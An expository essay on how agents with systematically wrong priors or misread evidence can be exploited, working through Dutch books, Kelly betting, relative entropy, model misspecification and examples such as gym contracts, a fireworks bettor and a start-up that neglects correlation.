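# Whether an agent with systematically wrong priors can be exploited by others

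## What a wrong prior is and what counts as being exploited

A prior is the set of probabilities an agent (a person, a firm or a computer program) assigns before it sees the evidence in question. An agent can obey every rule of probability and still have a systematically wrong prior, and other people can sometimes make money from the error. Economists, decision theorists and researchers on the foundations of artificial agents have studied when this happens, how much the agent can lose and what limits the loss.

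Gym memberships are a familiar example. *Paying Not to Go to the Gym* (DellaVigna and Malmendier, 2006) followed 7,752 members of three American health clubs over three years. Members on a flat monthly fee of more than $70 came 4.3 times a month on average, so they paid over $17 a visit, when a ten-visit pass would have cost $10 a visit. The average flat-fee member could have saved $600 over a whole membership. The simplest explanation is that people who sign up expect to go more often than they will, though some may have wanted the flat fee to motivate them to go. If so, the club profits from their mistaken expectation without having to deceive anyone.

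### Priors, likelihoods and Bayes' rule

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* entry uses a coin whose chance of landing heads is either 0.4 or 0.6. Suppose an agent gives probability 0.9 to the 0.4 coin and 0.1 to the 0.6 coin. Those two numbers are its prior. A likelihood is the probability the agent gives to a piece of evidence if a given hypothesis is true, so the likelihood of heads is 0.4 on one hypothesis and 0.6 on the other. Bayes' rule combines the two:

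P(hypothesis | evidence) = P(evidence | hypothesis) × P(hypothesis) / P(evidence)

Say the coin lands heads once. The agent multiplies 0.9 by 0.4 to get 0.36, and 0.1 by 0.6 to get 0.06. It then divides each by their total, 0.42, so that the results sum to 1. Its probability for the 0.4 coin falls from 0.9 to about 0.86. The agent still thinks the coin favours tails, but is slightly less confident.

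The support of a prior is the set of hypotheses to which it gives more than zero probability. Since the rule works by multiplication, a hypothesis that starts at zero stays at zero whatever the coin does. (Where the hypotheses form a continuous range, such as every bias between 0 and 1, any single value can have probability zero without harm. What matters then is that the prior gives some probability to every small interval around the truth.)

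### Four ways for starting beliefs to be wrong

The mildest mistake is to include the truth but give it too little weight. If the coin above really has a 0.6 chance of heads, the agent needs six more heads than tails before it favours the right hypothesis, which takes 30 tosses on average. Each further factor of ten against the truth adds only about 28 tosses. *Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2026) gives the general result that if the truth is in the prior's support, and the evidence does not depend on what the agent does, the probability left on false hypotheses shrinks exponentially. Anyone hoping to profit from the mistake then has limited time to do so. If the agent sees only the results of its own choices, the second condition fails, and the agent can keep a false belief about the options it never tries.

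Giving the truth zero probability is worse, and more evidence does not help. Suppose the coin is fair and the agent considers only the biases 0.25, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. Esponda and Pouzo show that the agent ends up certain of 0.6. That hypothesis is the closest to the truth in relative entropy, which is the average log-score lost per observation by believing a hypothesis instead of the true distribution. The agent will then overpay for bets on heads for as long as anyone sells them. If the only candidates are 0.25 and 0.75, which are equally far from the truth, the agent keeps swinging between near certainty in one and near certainty in the other, so someone betting against it would have to track which bias it currently favors.

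A wrong likelihood is a mistake about what the evidence means. In *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, Esponda and Pouzo (2016) describe an instructor who praises or criticises a student after one performance and then watches the next. The two performances are independent and the instructor influences neither, but the instructor assumes that, apart from the effect of the feedback, the student will tend to repeat the first performance. Because unusual results are rare, an unusually good performance is mostly followed by a worse one, and an unusually bad one by a better one. So an instructor who praises the good performances and criticises the bad ones will conclude that praise harms performance and criticism improves it, and further years of teaching will seem to confirm this.

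One could also describe this instructor as giving zero probability to "my feedback does nothing and the performances are independent". Economists call an agent misspecified both when its hypotheses leave out the truth and when its likelihoods are wrong. Wrong likelihoods are still worth distinguishing from wrong priors, because a wrong likelihood exposes an agent to a kind of loss that a badly weighted prior alone does not, as *A Dutch-book trap for misspecification* (Catonini and Lanzani, 2022) proves.

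Finally, the agent may never have thought of the truth at all. Unlike an agent that gives the true hypothesis zero probability, it then has no probability from which to quote a price for a bet on that hypothesis. Bayes' rule doesn't supply one when the agent later thinks of the hypothesis, a change philosophers call awareness growth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a physics student whose first fact about general relativity is that it accounts for a long-known anomaly in Mercury's orbit. The student sensibly loses some confidence in Newton's theory. Bayes' rule can't produce this loss, because it lowers confidence in a theory only when the probability of some evidence rises to 1 from a lower value, and the student never had a lower probability for this fact.

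### What makes an error systematic

Errors are systematic when they tend in the same direction across people or occasions, so that they do not cancel out and another party can predict them. If as many gym members underestimated their visits as overestimated them, for example, a club charging a flat fee would lose roughly as much on members who came often as it made on members who rarely came.

Errors that cancel out also cost an agent money. Aldous and Bruss (2020), in *Gambling under unknown probabilities as a proxy for real world decisions*, model two people who disagree about the chance of an event and bet at a price halfway between their estimates, staking more the further apart they are. Even if neither is biased, the one whose estimates vary less wins money on average, in proportion to the difference between their mean squared errors. By the same algebra, a constant bias of ten percentage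 points costs as much per bet as random errors with a typical size of ten points.

A person can reduce random errors by averaging several estimates, but averaging does not reduce a constant bias. A constant bias is also easier for others to exploit because the profitable side of the bet is the same every time, whereas nobody can tell beforehand which side to take against random errors.

### Senses of exploitation

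In the strictest sense, exploitation means a certain loss. A Dutch book is a set of bets, each acceptable to the agent, that together lose money whatever happens. Someone who is 75 percent confident of a claim and 30 percent confident of its denial will pay $75 for a ticket that pays $100 if the claim is true, and $30 for a ticket that pays $100 if it is false. Exactly one ticket pays, so the person loses $5. This person's confidence levels break the rules of probability. By the converse of the Dutch book theorem, an agent that follows those rules cannot lose this way, however strange its prior. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Dutch Book Arguments* points out that even for someone who breaks the rules, the loss is "sure" only if the bets take place, and the person can always decline them.

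For an agent that is coherent (one that follows the rules) but mistaken, the relevant kind of exploitation is expected exploitation, in which the agent loses to another party on average under the true probabilities, though not with certainty. The gym members were exploited in this sense, since anyone who paid $70 and then went three times a week would have come out ahead.

Catonini and Lanzani study a harsher version, in which a bookmaker offers bets on the state of the world after each piece of news, and the agent loses on average whichever state is true, so the bookmaker does not need to know the true state. They prove that an agent is safe from such schemes only if it updates by Bayes' rule with the correct likelihoods. If its likelihoods are correct and only its prior is odd, any set of bets it accepts will gain on average in at least one state it thinks possible, so the bookmaker needs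 some idea of the true state to profit from it.

The size of the agent's loss is separate from whether the loss is certain. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026), a paper on whether language models can reason by Bayes' rule, treats Dutch books as a yes-or-no test for this reason. Each bet pays the stake times a fixed quantity, so multiplying every stake by a thousand multiplies the loss by a thousand. Average losses scale in the same way. But the loss is unlimited only if the agent accepts the same price at any stake, and few agents do. People run out of money or become suspicious, and they rarely need more than one of some products, such as gym memberships. In Aldous and Bruss's betting model, a gambler buys contracts in proportion to the advantage they see, which limits the average loss per bet. This limit grows with the square of the gambler's error.

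An agent with wrong priors can also fall behind when no one is trying to exploit it. Aldous and Bruss consider a bettor who gets even money on events that are slightly more likely than not, and who stakes the share of wealth that would grow fastest if the bettor's beliefs were right (the Kelly rule). Suppose the true chance is 0.55. By their formula, a bettor who knows this stakes 10 percent each time and typically has about 150 times the starting wealth after 1,000 bets. A bettor who believes the chance is 0.58 stakes 16 percent and typically ends with about 25 times. At a believed chance of 0.60 wealth stops growing, and beyond that it shrinks. This is exploitation only in a loose sense, since no rival has gained from the bettor's overconfidence. It is still relevant because the usual defence against exploiters, refusing to deal with them, doesn't help here.

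### What the exploiter has to know

A bookmaker who knows what gamblers believe can sometimes profit from them without knowing the true probability. Aldous and Bruss imagine gamblers whose probabilities are spread evenly up to a distance L on either side of a consensus, and a monopoly bookmaker who sells contracts at one price and buys them at a lower one. If he centres the two prices on the consensus, he can sell as many contracts as he buys and keep the difference whatever happens. His profit is proportional to L². The gamblers need not be incoherent, because the profit comes from their disagreement with one another.

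If the bookmaker also knows the true probability, and the consensus is off by an amount Δ, the best achievable profit rises to the same multiple of L² + 3Δ². If gamblers are spread ten points either side of a consensus that is five points off, the profit is 75 percent higher. The extra profit comes from the gamblers' shared bias, and to collect it the bookmaker has to know whether the true probability is above or below the consensus. Aldous and Bruss quote the economist Steven Levitt's finding that real bookmakers do this, moving their prices away from the level that would balance the bets.

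However, a bookmaker's knowledge helps him only if it really is better than the gamblers'. When the gamblers' consensus is right and he sets prices around his own noisy estimate, a typical error of a third of L halves the best profit he can make.

Both requirements are easier to meet than they look. Catonini and Lanzani argue that a bookmaker can discover an agent's beliefs by trial and error, making offers and seeing which ones the agent takes. In a financial market there may be no bookmaker, since a trader can put together a losing set of assets unaided. Catonini and Lanzani also show that the bookmaker can be somewhat wrong about how the evidence arises, as long as this error is small compared with the bookmaker's disagreement with the agent. A gym needs even less, because it can post a menu of contracts and let customers sort themselves by how optimistic they are. Competition from another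 gym won't necessarily end the exploitation. *The Depth and Reach of Exploitation* (2026), a paper on contracts aimed at naive consumers, cites earlier work in which exploitation survives competition because firms cannot profit from correcting their customers' mistakes.

### Whether a prior can be wrong at all

Subjective Bayesians would object to the whole topic, because they hold that "every prior is permitted unless it fails to be coherent" (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Catonini and Lanzani accept a form of this view, saying that no prior over states is bad because there is no objective one to compare it with. Most economic models of people with different information nevertheless give everyone the same prior. In *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, Morris (1995) asked why economists accept that tastes are personal but not that probabilities are, when the standard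 theory derives both separately for each individual.

Some replies try to narrow the range of acceptable priors. Some theorems show that, under certain conditions, coherent agents must expect their opinions to merge as they gather shared evidence. But agents may lose money before that happens. Hanson (2006) instead asks agents to consider where their priors came from. It might be irrational, for example, to be more optimistic than your sister merely because you inherited different genes. This argument has some force against a prior whose holder can see that it is an accident. But Hanson allows people to hold different beliefs about the origins of priors, so the argument does not single out one prior as correct.

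When asking who loses money, we can call a prior right or wrong relative to a frequency, or to a data-generating process that someone can specify. Suppose a mint makes equal numbers of two kinds of coin, one with a 0.4 chance of heads and the other with a 0.6 chance. An agent that gives a prior of 0.9 to the first kind is wrong about that mint's coins, and will lose on average to someone who knows the mint and bets with the agent on many of them. Likelihoods are easier to judge than priors, because once a hypothesis states the chance of heads, a widely used norm called the Principal Principle requires the agent's likelihood to match it.

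Forecasters of one-off events such as elections and wars can be compared by their records, even though nobody learns the true probabilities. Aldous and Bruss describe tournaments in which contestants give probabilities for many such events. The penalty on each question is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Each contestant's expected penalty is the squared distance between the stated and true probabilities, plus an amount that is the same for everybody. Comparing totals therefore shows who is more accurate, given enough questions. Over 100 questions, a forecaster with a typical error of 15 percentage points beats one with a typical error of 20 only about three times in four.

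Calling a prior wrong means little for a single event with no such record and no agreed process behind it. Anyone could demonstrate only exploitation that does not depend on which state is true, either a Dutch book or a scheme that makes the agent lose on average in every state.

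## A bettor with the wrong odds on a coin

Suppose an agent believes that a coin lands heads half the time, when the true chance is 0.6. It will pay up to 50 cents for a ticket that pays $1 on heads or one that pays $1 on tails, and it will sell either ticket for 50 cents or more. The case is simple enough to calculate how much someone who knows the true chance can take from the agent, and how quickly.

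### Why nobody can make this agent lose for certain

Frank Ramsey remarked in passing in 1926 that a cunning bettor would be certain to profit from anyone whose degrees of belief break the laws of probability. Bruno de Finetti developed the idea in 1937. The laws of probability are that no probability is negative, that a certain truth has probability 1, and that if two claims can't both be true, the probability that one of them is true is the sum of their probabilities. The Dutch book theorem is that if an agent's betting prices break any of these laws, some set of bets at those prices is a Dutch book, which guarantees the agent a loss.

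The proof covers the laws one at a time. An agent with a negative price for a ticket will pay someone to take it, and can never get that money back. An agent that prices a certain truth at 90 cents will sell a ticket on it for 90 cents and then have to pay out $1. If A and B exclude each other, an agent that prices each at 30 cents and "A or B" at 70 cents will buy the "A or B" ticket and sell the other two, which leaves it 10 cents down. It can't recover the 10 cents, because whenever the ticket it bought pays out, so does one of the tickets it sold.

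This alone is no reason to obey the laws. Hájek (2008), in *Dutch Book Arguments*, points out that, for all this shows, people with coherent beliefs might be open to sure losses too. John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman independently ruled this out in 1955 by proving the converse, that if an agent's prices obey the laws, no finite set of bets at those prices loses for certain. *Dutch Book Arguments and Consistency* gives the idea of the proof. By the agent's own probabilities, each bet at the agent's prices gains zero on average, so any finite set of them does too. A set that lost in every case would have a negative average, so no such set exists.

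Suppose the agent buys *a* tickets on heads and *b* tickets on tails, where a negative number means a sale. Each ticket costs 50 cents and pays $1 if it wins. The agent gains (*a* − *b*)/2 dollars if the coin lands heads and loses the same amount if it lands tails, so it can't lose both ways. Nor can it be guaranteed a loss over a hundred tosses, even if the bookmaker changes the stakes after each one. The agent gives every sequence of heads and tails the same probability, and its gains average zero over all the sequences, so it must at least break even in one of them.

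Hájek observes that a bookmaker who knows how every bet will turn out can take the agent's money as things actually turn out, but not in every other way they might have turned out. This knowledge therefore would not help the bookmaker find bets that win however the coin lands.

### The average loss

The informed person bets on heads and the agent bets on tails. For each dollar the agent stakes at even money, it wins a dollar with probability 0.4 and loses a dollar with probability 0.6, so it loses 20 cents on average. The agent expects to break even, so slightly better odds are enough to persuade it to bet. If the informed person offers $1.02 against each dollar, the agent expects to gain a cent but loses 19.2 cents on average.

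Luck can hide this for a while. After ten one-dollar bets at even money, the agent has about a 17 percent chance of being ahead. After 100 bets, it has lost $20 on average, and its chance of being ahead is about 2 percent. After 1,000 bets, that chance is less than one in a billion. The chance falls because the average loss grows in proportion to the number of bets, while the typical random swing grows only with the square root of that number.

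A guaranteed loss can be much smaller than the 20 percent of its outlay that the coherent agent with the wrong odds loses on average. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who is 51 percent confident of a claim and also 51 percent confident of its denial. This person pays $1.02 for a pair of tickets that together return $1, losing 2 percent of the outlay.

### How fast the informed side can grow rich

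Suppose the agent accepts a stake of any size at even odds. The informed bettor could maximise average wealth by staking everything on heads each time, but would have a 0.6 percent chance of surviving ten tosses. In 1956 John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, proposed a better rule, which is to stake the fraction of wealth that maximises the average logarithm of wealth after the toss. Each toss multiplies the bettor's wealth by some factor, so the logarithm of wealth changes by the sum of the logarithms of these factors. Over many tosses this sum stays close to the number of tosses times the average logarithm, so a bettor who follows Kelly's rule almost certainly ends up ahead of anyone staking a different fixed fraction.

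If the bettor stakes a fraction *f* on heads, wealth is multiplied by 1 + *f* or by 1 − *f*, and the average growth in log wealth per toss is

g(f) = 0.6 ln(1 + f) + 0.4 ln(1 − f)

The slope of this function is 0.6/(1 + f) − 0.4/(1 − f), which is zero at f = 0.2. So the Kelly rule stakes 20 percent of wealth on each toss, and growth is 0.6 ln 1.2 + 0.4 ln 0.8, or about 0.020. At that rate wealth typically doubles every 34 tosses and grows about 7.5-fold over 100.

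This growth rate is also the relative entropy between the agent's belief and the truth. For a true chance *p* and a believed chance *q*, relative entropy is

D(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

With p = 0.6 and q = 0.5, the two ratios are 1.2 and 0.8, the same factors as before. They match at any odds, as shown by a bettor who spends all their wealth on tickets, with a share *p* on heads at price *q* and a share 1 − *p* on tails at price 1 − *q*. Heads multiplies wealth by p/q and tails multiplies it by (1 − p)/(1 − q), so the average log growth is D(p, q). At even odds, spending 60 percent on heads and 40 percent on tails is equivalent to staking 20 percent on heads, because the other 40 percent on heads cancels the 40 percent on tails. A bettor who divides the money according to some other probability *r* grows at D(p, q) − D(p, r). Relative entropy is never negative, so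 no division gives a higher average log growth than the one based on the true probability.

By the last formula, the informed side only needs an estimate closer to the truth than the agent's, in relative entropy, to make money in the long run. Aldous and Bruss approximate the growth rate for a bettor whose estimates have random errors and who bets only when the estimate shows an advantage. By their formula, a bettor with a typical error of five percentage points about this coin would still get about three quarters of the full growth rate on average. With a typical error of ten points, as large as the agent's own mistake, the bettor would get about a quarter.

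For probabilities near the middle, relative entropy is roughly proportional to the square of the error. If the coin's true chance were 0.55 instead of 0.6, the best growth rate would fall from 0.020 to 0.005. Aldous and Bruss rightly exclude rare events from this rule, because small errors in their probabilities can lead to much larger losses than the rule predicts. If an agent gives a probability of 0.1 percent to something that happens 1 percent of the time, it is off by less than one percentage point, but a Kelly bettor's wealth can grow at a rate of 0.014 per trial at its expense. An agent that gives zero probability to something possible will give away tickets on it, and the relative entropy is infinite.

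The agent's wealth sets a limit on all this. If it started with as much money as the informed bettor, it would run out after about 35 tosses on average. (In a market with many traders, relative entropy also helps to determine whose share of the total wealth grows.)

### What learning repairs

So far the agent has learned nothing from the tosses. Now suppose its prior gives weight *w* to the true hypothesis, that the chance of heads is 0.6, and the remaining weight to the hypothesis that the chance is 0.5. The agent updates by Bayes' rule and changes its prices after every toss.

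Write P for the probability of the whole sequence of tosses if the true hypothesis holds, and M for the probability the agent's prior gives to that sequence. M is the product of the agent's successive predictions, so ln P − ln M is its total log loss compared with someone who knew the truth from the start. The agent's probability for the sequence is a weighted sum over its hypotheses, so

M = w × P + (the other hypotheses' contributions) ≥ w × P

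and therefore ln P − ln M ≤ ln(1/w).

This limit holds for every sequence of tosses, not only on average. If w = 0.001, the total log loss can never exceed ln 1,000, or about 6.9. An informed bettor who follows the Kelly rule at the agent's current prices multiplies their wealth by exactly P/M, so they can never gain more than a thousandfold, however long they bet. Against an agent that never learned, the bettor would typically pass a thousandfold gain after about 340 tosses and keep gaining.

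The agent learns slowly in this example. If it initially gives the truth a probability of 0.001, it needs about 340 tosses on average before it thinks the truth as likely as not. Each further tenfold cut in that initial probability adds about 114 tosses, compared with only 28 when the choice was between 0.4 and 0.6. Because 0.5 is harder than 0.4 to tell apart from 0.6, the agent loses less on each toss but goes on losing for longer. The limit on its total loss is ln(1/w) in both cases.

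However, the limit applies to log loss, and an opponent who bets a fixed sum on each toss can, given enough time, win more from an agent with a smaller error. At a dollar a toss, our agent loses roughly $65 before it gives the truth even odds. If the true chance were 0.51 and the agent gave that hypothesis the same starting weight of 0.001, it would lose only two cents per toss, but it would need about 34,500 tosses to reach even odds and would lose roughly $650 on the way.

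### When the truth has no weight

If *w* is zero, the inequality sets no limit. Like the agent with four wrong biases for a fair coin, this agent settles on the hypothesis closest to the truth in relative entropy, as the statistician Robert Berk proved in 1966 under fairly general conditions. This happens because each toss moves the log odds between any two hypotheses, on average, by the difference between their relative entropies from the truth. If the agent considers only 0.5 and 0.75, and the true chance is 0.6, the relative entropies are 0.020 and 0.054. The log odds then move by about 0.034 per toss in favour of 0.5, and after 200 tosses the agent typically favours it by about 900 to 1.

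From then on it loses about 0.020 in log score on every toss, which comes to 20 after 1,000 tosses and 200 after 10,000.

The hypothesis closest to the truth in relative entropy is not always the one that loses the agent the least money. Suppose an event happens 10 percent of the time, and the agent's only hypotheses are 1 percent and 25 percent. Under Bayes' rule it will settle on 25 percent, because the log score heavily penalises forecasts that treat an event as almost impossible when it then happens. The agent will pay 25 cents for tickets worth 10 cents on average, losing 15 cents on each. If it had settled on 1 percent, it would have sold those tickets for a cent and lost 9 cents on each. Settling on the closest hypothesis limits how much a Kelly bettor can win from the agent, but not how much someone buying or selling one ticket at a time can win.

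An agent might correct its odds by keeping records. Aldous and Bruss describe a forecaster who notices that only 15 percent of the events given a 20 percent chance happen, and from then on says 15 percent whenever the old method gives 20. Our agent could notice that heads is coming up 60 percent of the time and change its price to match. But if its prior gives 0.6 no weight, it can never make that change by Bayes' rule, and planning to make it anyway exposes the agent to a Dutch book. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out David Lewis's general scheme for constructing such a book.

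Suppose the agent is certain that the coin's chance of heads is 0.5, but plans to switch to 0.6 if at least 60 of the first 100 tosses land heads. It gives that outcome a probability of 2.8 percent. Before the first toss, a bookmaker pays the agent 50 cents for a ticket worth $1 if toss 101 lands heads. The sale is void unless at least 60 heads appear. If they do, the bookmaker sells the agent an identical ticket at its new price of 60 cents and makes 10 cents. To profit in the other case as well, the bookmaker also sells the agent a side bet before the first toss, for 0.28 cents, that pays 10 cents if at least 60 heads appear. The agent thinks each deal is fair when it makes it, but loses 0.28 cents whatever happens.

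This loss is certain, but it is tiny compared with the 10 cents the agent would otherwise lose, on average, on every dollar ticket it trades with the informed bettor. The agent can also avoid it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, following Bas van Fraassen, notes that the scheme works only against someone who has decided in advance on a particular way to depart from Bayes' rule. A bookmaker can't use it against an agent that changes its mind when its record looks bad, without having planned how.

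### Ignorance and irrationality

Christopher Hitchcock argued in 2004 that whether an agent with the wrong odds is irrational depends partly on what a bookmaker has to know to exploit it. To exploit someone who breaks the laws of probability, a bookmaker needs to know only that person's beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts this with William Talbott's example of a diner who is 99 percent sure of having eaten spaghetti last night but expects to have forgotten by next year. Because the diner eats spaghetti one night in ten, they will then put the probability of having eaten it that night at 10 percent. Forgetting a dinner is not a failure of reasoning, yet a bookmaker who trades with the diner both now and next year can be sure of a profit. To do so, the bookmaker may need information that the diner will have lost by then.

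The coin is clearly a case of ignorance, since a bookmaker with only the agent's information would not know which side to bet on. The losses show only that the agent doesn't know something about the coin.

Hitchcock's criterion has trouble with other cases. Someone may fail to see that a complicated statement is a logical truth, and a bookmaker would need unusual logical knowledge to profit from the mistake. But if such beliefs are at fault because they are inconsistent, the bookmaker's knowledge is irrelevant. In an example from David Christensen, you are about to take a drug that will make you almost certain that you can fly. A bookmaker who knows no more than you do can guarantee a profit by betting with you before and after you take it, yet you are right not to believe now that you will be able to fly.

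In *Distorted Reflection*, Briggs (2009) instead asks of the drug case whether the same bets would lose in every possible world, including worlds where you had different beliefs. Bets against someone who breaks the laws of probability would, but the bets against the person taking the drug lose only in worlds where that person has their actual beliefs. Briggs concludes that such a person is self-doubting, meaning that they suspect their own beliefs are or will become incoherent, and that self-doubt is often perfectly reasonable. The coin bettor has done nothing wrong on this test either, since a bet on tails wins in every world where the coin lands tails.

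An agent that knew the chance was 0.6 and still priced heads at 50 cents would be harder to excuse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a construction by Richard Pettigrew in which such an agent accepts bets that lose on average whatever the chances are. According to the entry, an average loss is weaker evidence of irrationality than a sure loss, but this agent had the information it needed to set the right price.

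The agent loses just as much money even though it is blameless. It might do better if it asked why a stranger is so keen to bet on heads and treated the offer as evidence about the coin.

### Whether coherence protects advanced agents

Some writers on artificial intelligence have used sure-loss arguments to predict how very capable systems will behave. *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (Bales, 2023) examines one version of this argument. The first premise is that an agent that does not maximise expected utility will accept some series of trades that is certain to leave it worse off. The second is that developers and competition will push capable systems away from such weaknesses. The conclusion is that capable systems will act as if they maximise expected utility.

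Bales rejects this argument, partly because nobody has shown that violating continuity, one of the axioms behind expected utility, leads to a certain loss. An agent that violates it may, perhaps unwisely, pay a penny to avoid a one-in-a-billion risk of something terrible, and still pay a penny however small the risk becomes.

The objection relevant to the coin is that people seldom exploit each other through sure-loss trades. Investors profit from understanding the market better than the person on the other side of the trade, fraudsters supply false information, and employers and governments use economic or military power. An agent whose preferences satisfy every axiom can still be exploited in all these ways. The coin bettor is an extreme example, since it is perfectly coherent yet loses a fifth of everything it stakes.

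Bales notes that exact expected-utility reasoning is computationally intractable for an agent with a detailed picture of the world, and that developers could spend the effort of making a system coherent on improving, say, its financial reasoning instead. For the two bettors above, that is clearly the better use of effort, because making the 51-and-51-percent bettor coherent saves 2 percent of the outlay, while teaching the other one the coin's true chance saves 20 percent. Bales also observes that many company boards decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences that invite sure-loss trades, yet these companies survive in a highly competitive environment.

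Coherence still has some value. Bales allows that pressure to avoid exploitation will probably push AI systems some way towards maximising expected utility, especially in situations they meet often or where someone is likely to take advantage of them. Coherent updating also does more for an agent whose prior gives the truth some weight w, because that weight limits its losses to ln(1/w). Without that weight, even a coherent agent has no limit on its losses.

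Sure-loss trades might be a more serious threat to AI systems than to people. Bales mentions that an adversary might get access to a system's source code, which could make some kinds of exploitation more likely. Someone who could work out a system's preferences from its code would not have to find a losing series of trades by trial and error. They could also learn the odds at which the system would bet, and if they knew more about the world than the system did, they could win its money even if its preferences were coherent.

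## Bets and offers made to an agent that misreads evidence

An agent that starts with the wrong odds on a coin can still read each toss correctly, but one with wrong likelihoods misjudges what the evidence shows. Even if it follows Bayes' rule exactly, it may conclude too much from one piece of news and too little from another. A bookmaker who understands the news better can then profit without having any extra information about which state is true.

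### When the loss is certain

Catonini and Lanzani assume a risk-neutral agent, which accepts any bet it expects to gain from, however high the stakes. A bookmaker can offer it a new bet after each piece of news. They prove that the bookmaker can find bets on which the agent may lose and can never come out ahead if and only if the agent's belief at some point is not a weighted average of the beliefs it might hold next. An agent that updates by Bayes' rule is safe from such bets, even with the wrong likelihoods, because its present belief is the average of its possible next beliefs, each weighted by the probability the agent gives to the news that would produce it.

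The running example is a man called Larry who wants to watch the New Year's fireworks. The city will hold them at the main square, the marina or the central park, but won't say which. In one version, Larry's bus never goes to the right place. Before he leaves, he gives the marina a probability of 2/3 and the other two places 1/6 each. Once the bus has taken him to a wrong place, he thinks the remaining two are equally likely. His probability for the marina therefore always falls, to zero if the bus took him there and to 1/2 if it took him elsewhere.

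A bookmaker can profit from this fall in Larry's confidence. Before the bus comes, she offers him a bet in which he wins $11 if the fireworks are at the marina and loses $20 if they are not. He expects to gain 67 cents. If the bus goes to the square or the park, she offers a second bet in which he loses $12 if the fireworks are at the marina and wins $19 if they are not. He expects to gain $3.50 from this one. Together, the two bets cost him $1 wherever the fireworks are. If the bus goes to the marina, the fireworks are not there, and he loses $20 on the first bet.

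A Bayesian agent would never accept such a pair of bets, for the same reason that no one can make the coherent coin bettor certain to lose money.

The protection fails if an agent still gives some probability to a state that the evidence has ruled out. Suppose Larry stands at a dark, silent marina and gives a 1 percent chance to the fireworks being there. He will accept a bet that pays him $10,000 if they are at the marina and costs him $50 if they are elsewhere, and he is certain to lose the $50.

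### A loss on average wherever the fireworks are

To avoid losing on average in every state, the agent needs the correct likelihoods as well as Bayes' rule. (In Catonini and Lanzani's theorem, its prior can be a ranked list of priors. The agent turns to the next one on the list when the ones above it give zero probability to what it sees.)

Now suppose that Larry's bus may go to the right place. The red bus goes to the square, the blue bus to the marina and the green bus to the park. They arrive in that order at equal intervals, wherever the fireworks are, and Larry takes the first one that comes. If it takes him to the wrong place, he regrets not leaving home a little earlier and becomes 75 percent confident that the previous bus would have been the right one.

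The bookmaker follows him and offers him a bet whenever he arrives at the wrong place. He wins $9 if the fireworks are where the previous bus went and loses $10 if they are at the remaining location. He expects to gain 0.75 × $9 − 0.25 × $10 = $4.25, so he accepts.

Suppose the fireworks are at the square. Larry has a one-third chance of catching each of the three buses. If he catches the red bus, he sees the fireworks and makes no bet. If he catches the blue bus, he bets on the square and wins $9. If he catches the green bus, he bets on the marina and loses $10. On average he loses 33 cents, and he loses the same amount if the fireworks are at the marina or the park, so the bookmaker doesn't need to know where they are.

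No prior could have led Larry to these beliefs if he had understood the buses. A wrong bus rules out one location and should leave the odds between the other two unchanged. But Larry's beliefs make the square three times as likely as the park, the park three times as likely as the marina, and the marina three times as likely as the square. Catonini and Lanzani's general condition for safety rules out such circles. It requires that if the agent corrects its odds between two states for how likely each state is to produce the news, it gets the same answer in every situation it might be in.

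Larry takes only one bus, so his average loss is partly an average over buses he might have caught. It becomes a real loss when many people like him go out on the same night, or when one person faces similar choices repeatedly. Showing him all three bets in advance would not necessarily help, because if he wrongly believes that the buses depend on the location of the fireworks, he will calculate that the bets gain on average for at least one location.

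### Why a wrong prior alone does not have this effect

Write μ(s) for the agent's prior probability of state s, p(h|s) for the chance that state s produces news h, and g(s,h) for what the agent gains in state s from the bet it accepts after news h. Let P(h) be the probability that the agent gives to the news beforehand. Bayes' rule says that μ(s) p(h|s) = P(h) μ(s|h), and therefore

Σₛ μ(s) Σₕ p(h|s) g(s,h) = Σₕ P(h) Σₛ μ(s|h) g(s,h)

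The right-hand side is the sum of the gains the agent expects at the time it accepts each bet, weighted by how likely it thinks the news is. This sum is positive because the agent accepts only bets it expects to gain from. The left-hand side is the agent's average gain in each state, weighted by its prior. If the agent lost on average in every state, the left-hand side would be negative, which is impossible.

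The argument works for any prior μ, however strange, as long as p describes both how often the news really arrives and how the agent interprets it. When the two differ, the equation no longer holds, and the agent can lose in every state.

Suppose Larry understands the buses but is 90 percent sure, for no good reason, that the fireworks are at the marina. He will accept bets that are terrible if the fireworks are at the square but make him money if they are at the marina.

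### A start-up that ignores runs of success

Some people treat related pieces of evidence as independent, an error known as correlation neglect. Catonini and Lanzani apply their theorem to a start-up that makes this error about its own milestones.

The company is either good or bad. A good company reaches its first milestone with probability 2/3, and each later one with probability 3/4 after a success and 1/2 after a failure. A bad company reaches its first milestone with probability 1/3, and each later one with probability 1/2 after a success and 1/4 after a failure. The start-up wrongly thinks that a good company reaches every milestone with probability 2/3 and a bad one with probability 1/3, regardless of earlier results. It initially thinks it is equally likely to be good or bad.

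Ownership of a start-up is worth 2/3 if the company is good and 1/3 if it is bad. A venture capitalist waits for the results of four milestones and makes an offer only if she sees one of two records. If the record is success, failure, failure, success, she offers to buy the company for 0.51. If it is four successes, she offers a cheap loan worth 0.01 to the start-up, on the condition that she gets half the company if it turns out to be bad.

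| | Success, failure, failure, success | Four successes |
|---|---|---|
| Start-up's probability that it is good | 0.50 | 0.94 |
| True chance of this record if good | 0.0417 | 0.2813 |
| True chance of this record if bad | 0.0313 | 0.0417 |
| Start-up's gain from the deal if good | −0.157 | +0.010 |
| Start-up's gain from the deal if bad | +0.177 | −0.157 |

The start-up accepts both offers. After the mixed record it values itself at 0.50, so 0.51 seems a good price. After four successes it thinks there is only a 1 in 17 chance of having to give up half the company, and it expects to gain slightly from the loan. But across the two deals, good companies lose 0.0037 on average and bad companies lose 0.0010. If a unit is a million dollars, that is about $3,700 per good company and $1,000 per bad one, including the many that never receive an offer.

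The start-up overrates streaks. Two failures in a row are weaker evidence than two independent failures, because the first failure makes the second more likely. If good and bad companies are equally common, the mixed record should leave the start-up 57 percent confident that it is good, and it would then value itself at 0.524. Four successes should make it 87 percent confident, not 94 percent, so the risk of giving up half the company is more than twice what it thinks.

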